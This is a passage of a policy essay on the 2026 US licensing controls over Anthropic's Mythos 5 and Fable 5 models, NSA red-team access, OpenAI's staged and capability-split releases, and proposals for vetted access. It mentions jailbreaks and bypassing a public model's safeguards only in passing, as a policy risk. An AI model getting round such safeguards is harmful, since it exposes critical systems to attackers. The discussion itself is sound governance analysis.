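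The official who spoke to Axios gave yet another reason, that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. A short delay for everyone would make sense for this purpose, but defenders also needed the model to find the weaknesses. More than 30 people from industry and universities made this point in a letter to the administration (Kelley, 2026, *Industry and academia call on administration to free Anthropic’s AI model*), and the NSA soon provided an example.

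### Why parts of the NSA lost access

The NSA's red teams, which test the U.S. government's own networks by trying to break into them, lost access to Mythos 5 even though the controls were aimed at foreigners. They had permission to use Mythos only through Project Glasswing, so their access ended when Anthropic switched off Mythos 5 for its partners. According to Defense One, other parts of the agency might still have been able to use earlier versions under separate arrangements.

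Senator Mark Warner said that the NSA's director had told him Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. An unnamed official later said that Warner had misunderstood, and that the work was an authorised test of internal networks. Even on the official's milder account, the controls took the model away from red teams that had apparently been finding weaknesses in systems the government wanted to strengthen.

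A copy of the weights on the NSA's own machines, like the copy of o3 at Los Alamos, would have kept running, and American staff would not have needed a licence to use it. But it would not have helped against the February order.

### The approved list of 26 June

After two weeks of talks, Lutnick let some organisations use Mythos 5 again. ARY News' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026) reports that there were more than 100, including many of the largest American companies, and that many were already part of Glasswing. Fable 5 remained unavailable, even though it had the stronger safeguards. On 30 June, Lutnick ended the licence requirement for both models. The table shows who could use each model at each stage.

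| Period in 2026 | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | A small number of Glasswing partners | The public |
| 12–26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26–30 June | More than 100 approved US organisations | No customers |
| From 1 July | Approved US organisations, with more US and foreign partners to follow | The public worldwide, in stages |

No national laboratory is publicly known to have been on the list. Lutnick put the names in an unpublished annex. Semafor reported that the list included government agencies, and Anthropic described the users as organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. A laboratory that works on electric grid security could fit that description, but so could a power company. According to GovConWire, the Commerce Department did not disclose its selection criteria either.

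An approved organisation could give its foreign employees access to Mythos 5, and Anthropic's foreign employees regained access too. This was less restrictive than MCNP's individual licences, but the exemption depended on employment. Laboratories often host visiting scientists paid by foreign universities, who might not have qualified even if they worked alongside employees who did.

Foreign organisations had to wait for access to Mythos. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that Anthropic offered the European Union access in early June after weeks of negotiation, and that the EU lost it within days. The controls also cut off AI safety institutes outside the United States, which look for dangerous behaviour before criminals or hostile states can exploit it. Excluding them probably reduced what the US government could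 learn. When the controls ended, Anthropic said it would coordinate with the government on admitting more foreign partners to Mythos, according to MLex (2026). The Commerce Department therefore kept some influence over access without requiring licences.

Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic also promised to give federal authorities new frontier models to test before release, and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Such a scale could help distinguish a minor bypass from a dangerous one, a distinction the two sides had failed to agree on in June. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick had reserved the right to "reevaluate and adjust" the licence requirements, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026).

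The executive order of 2 June ruled out mandatory licensing of AI models and asked companies to submit them for testing voluntarily. Ten days later, Commerce imposed a licence requirement backed by criminal penalties. Spencer Fane argues that this makes the voluntary system coercive in practice. That seems right, at least for companies that saw what happened to Anthropic after it declined a request to pause.

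### OpenAI's staged releases

On 26 June OpenAI also limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the government's request. The Next Web (2026) reports that each partner was approved individually. OpenAI called the limit a short-term step towards a wider release. The company avoided an abrupt shutdown like Anthropic's because customers did not yet depend on the model.

In September, OpenAI divided access to GPT-6 Astra by capability. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber abilities. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests but keeps the model's other skills. The restriction therefore has very little effect on materials scientists, but it may deny researchers who study computer attacks the capabilities they need most.

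This resembles Anthropic's split between Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and has the same weakness if someone bypasses the public version's safeguards. But no public order required OpenAI to exclude every foreigner from Astra, and the company could restrict one of the model's abilities without withdrawing the whole model.

### Vetted access for biology and chemistry

A similar split could help biologists and chemists, whose legitimate questions about pathogens or toxic compounds may trigger a model's safeguards. The Washington Examiner describes Mythos as reserved for "cybersecurity and scientific organizations", but Anthropic said the June release of Mythos 5 was for defensive cybersecurity. Neither account gives conditions for biology or chemistry laboratories to apply.

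The Cambridge trial by Hong and colleagues is one example of such access. Its novices could use models without safety classifiers, but only within the experiment. A permanent scheme could add conditions for each user, as RSICC does for MCNP.

Biology probably needs a requirement that cybersecurity doesn't, which is that someone check the applicant's laboratory and its safety procedures as well as their identity. Defenders can send everyone a repair for a software flaw, often within days, but there may be no equivalent repair for a new pathogen. An AI company is poorly placed to inspect a laboratory, so it would have to rely on a university's biosafety committee or a government inspector.

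### Who should choose the users

Suppose a computer scientist at an American university studies the software that controls electric grids. She wants to use Mythos 5 to find flaws in it, because Fable 5 refuses the necessary requests. Her postdoctoral researcher, a Brazilian citizen, would do most of the work.

Anthropic could admit the whole team in an afternoon. It knows its model better than anyone else, can monitor how the researchers use it and can suspend them quickly. Glasswing already had foreign members, so the postdoc's citizenship would not have been an automatic obstacle. However, the early partners were mostly large firms that Anthropic selected, and it might never have noticed a small university group. If the company turned the scientist down, she would have nowhere to appeal. Anthropic also lacks the government's intelligence about foreign services, which may explain the dispute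 over the Korean partner.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, favours extensive safety testing but objected to "the government picking the customers". OpenAI has a commercial interest in choosing its own customers, though it cooperated with the government's approval of customers for GPT-5.6. His objection is still fair, because an official who controls a list of approved companies can reward friends and punish critics. John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech group, told Reuters that nobody knew how the government had picked the companies.

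The Commerce Department's rules would have treated the team in three different ways in under three weeks, although the researcher's skills, intentions and project did not change. From 12 June the postdoc needed a licence, and Anthropic had switched the model off, so the American scientist could not use it either. From 26 June both could have used it if their university had been on the list and employed the postdoc directly. After 30 June Commerce required no licence, though Anthropic still restricted Mythos 5.

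Commerce does have a legitimate role, because it can learn from the intelligence agencies that an applicant works for a foreign army, and it can punish someone who lies on an application. But it could do this under a published rule that specifies the capability of concern, the evidence required and a deadline for decisions. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could start by publishing a technical definition of the models it is worried about. Anthropic has accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided it uses a statutory process "grounded in technical facts", as quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026).

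One option is to let no one decide who gets access and to rely on ordinary law. The team could buy Mythos 5 like any other software, and the police would deal with anyone who used it to break into a computer. The postdoc would not be delayed, and no official or company could favour some users over others. The argument is strong where rival models have the same ability, which is why the House members asked about open-weight models. Chatham House likewise argues that restrictions will not fully prevent valuable technology from spreading. But prosecutors act after an attack, and many attackers live in countries that will not hand them over. Delaying access by even a few months could give the owners of a power grid time to repair it, so relying on criminal law alone seems reckless for the strongest cyber models.

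**An independent body** could receive an application from the university, check both researchers and the project, and give a reasoned decision that they could appeal. It would have less commercial interest than Anthropic and, if properly protected, less reason than Commerce to favour political allies. But it would need clearances to see the intelligence on foreign services and expertise to judge the model, and the government and the companies have most of both. It would also take time to set up. If it then needed six months to approve the postdoc, a quarter of a two-year research contract would pass before the work began.

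Dividing these tasks would probably serve the scientist best. The government would publish the rule and warn about particular people, a body outside the company would decide on applications, and Anthropic would monitor use and suspend suspicious accounts. RSICC already works partly this way. It is not independent of the government, but applicants can read its conditions before they apply.
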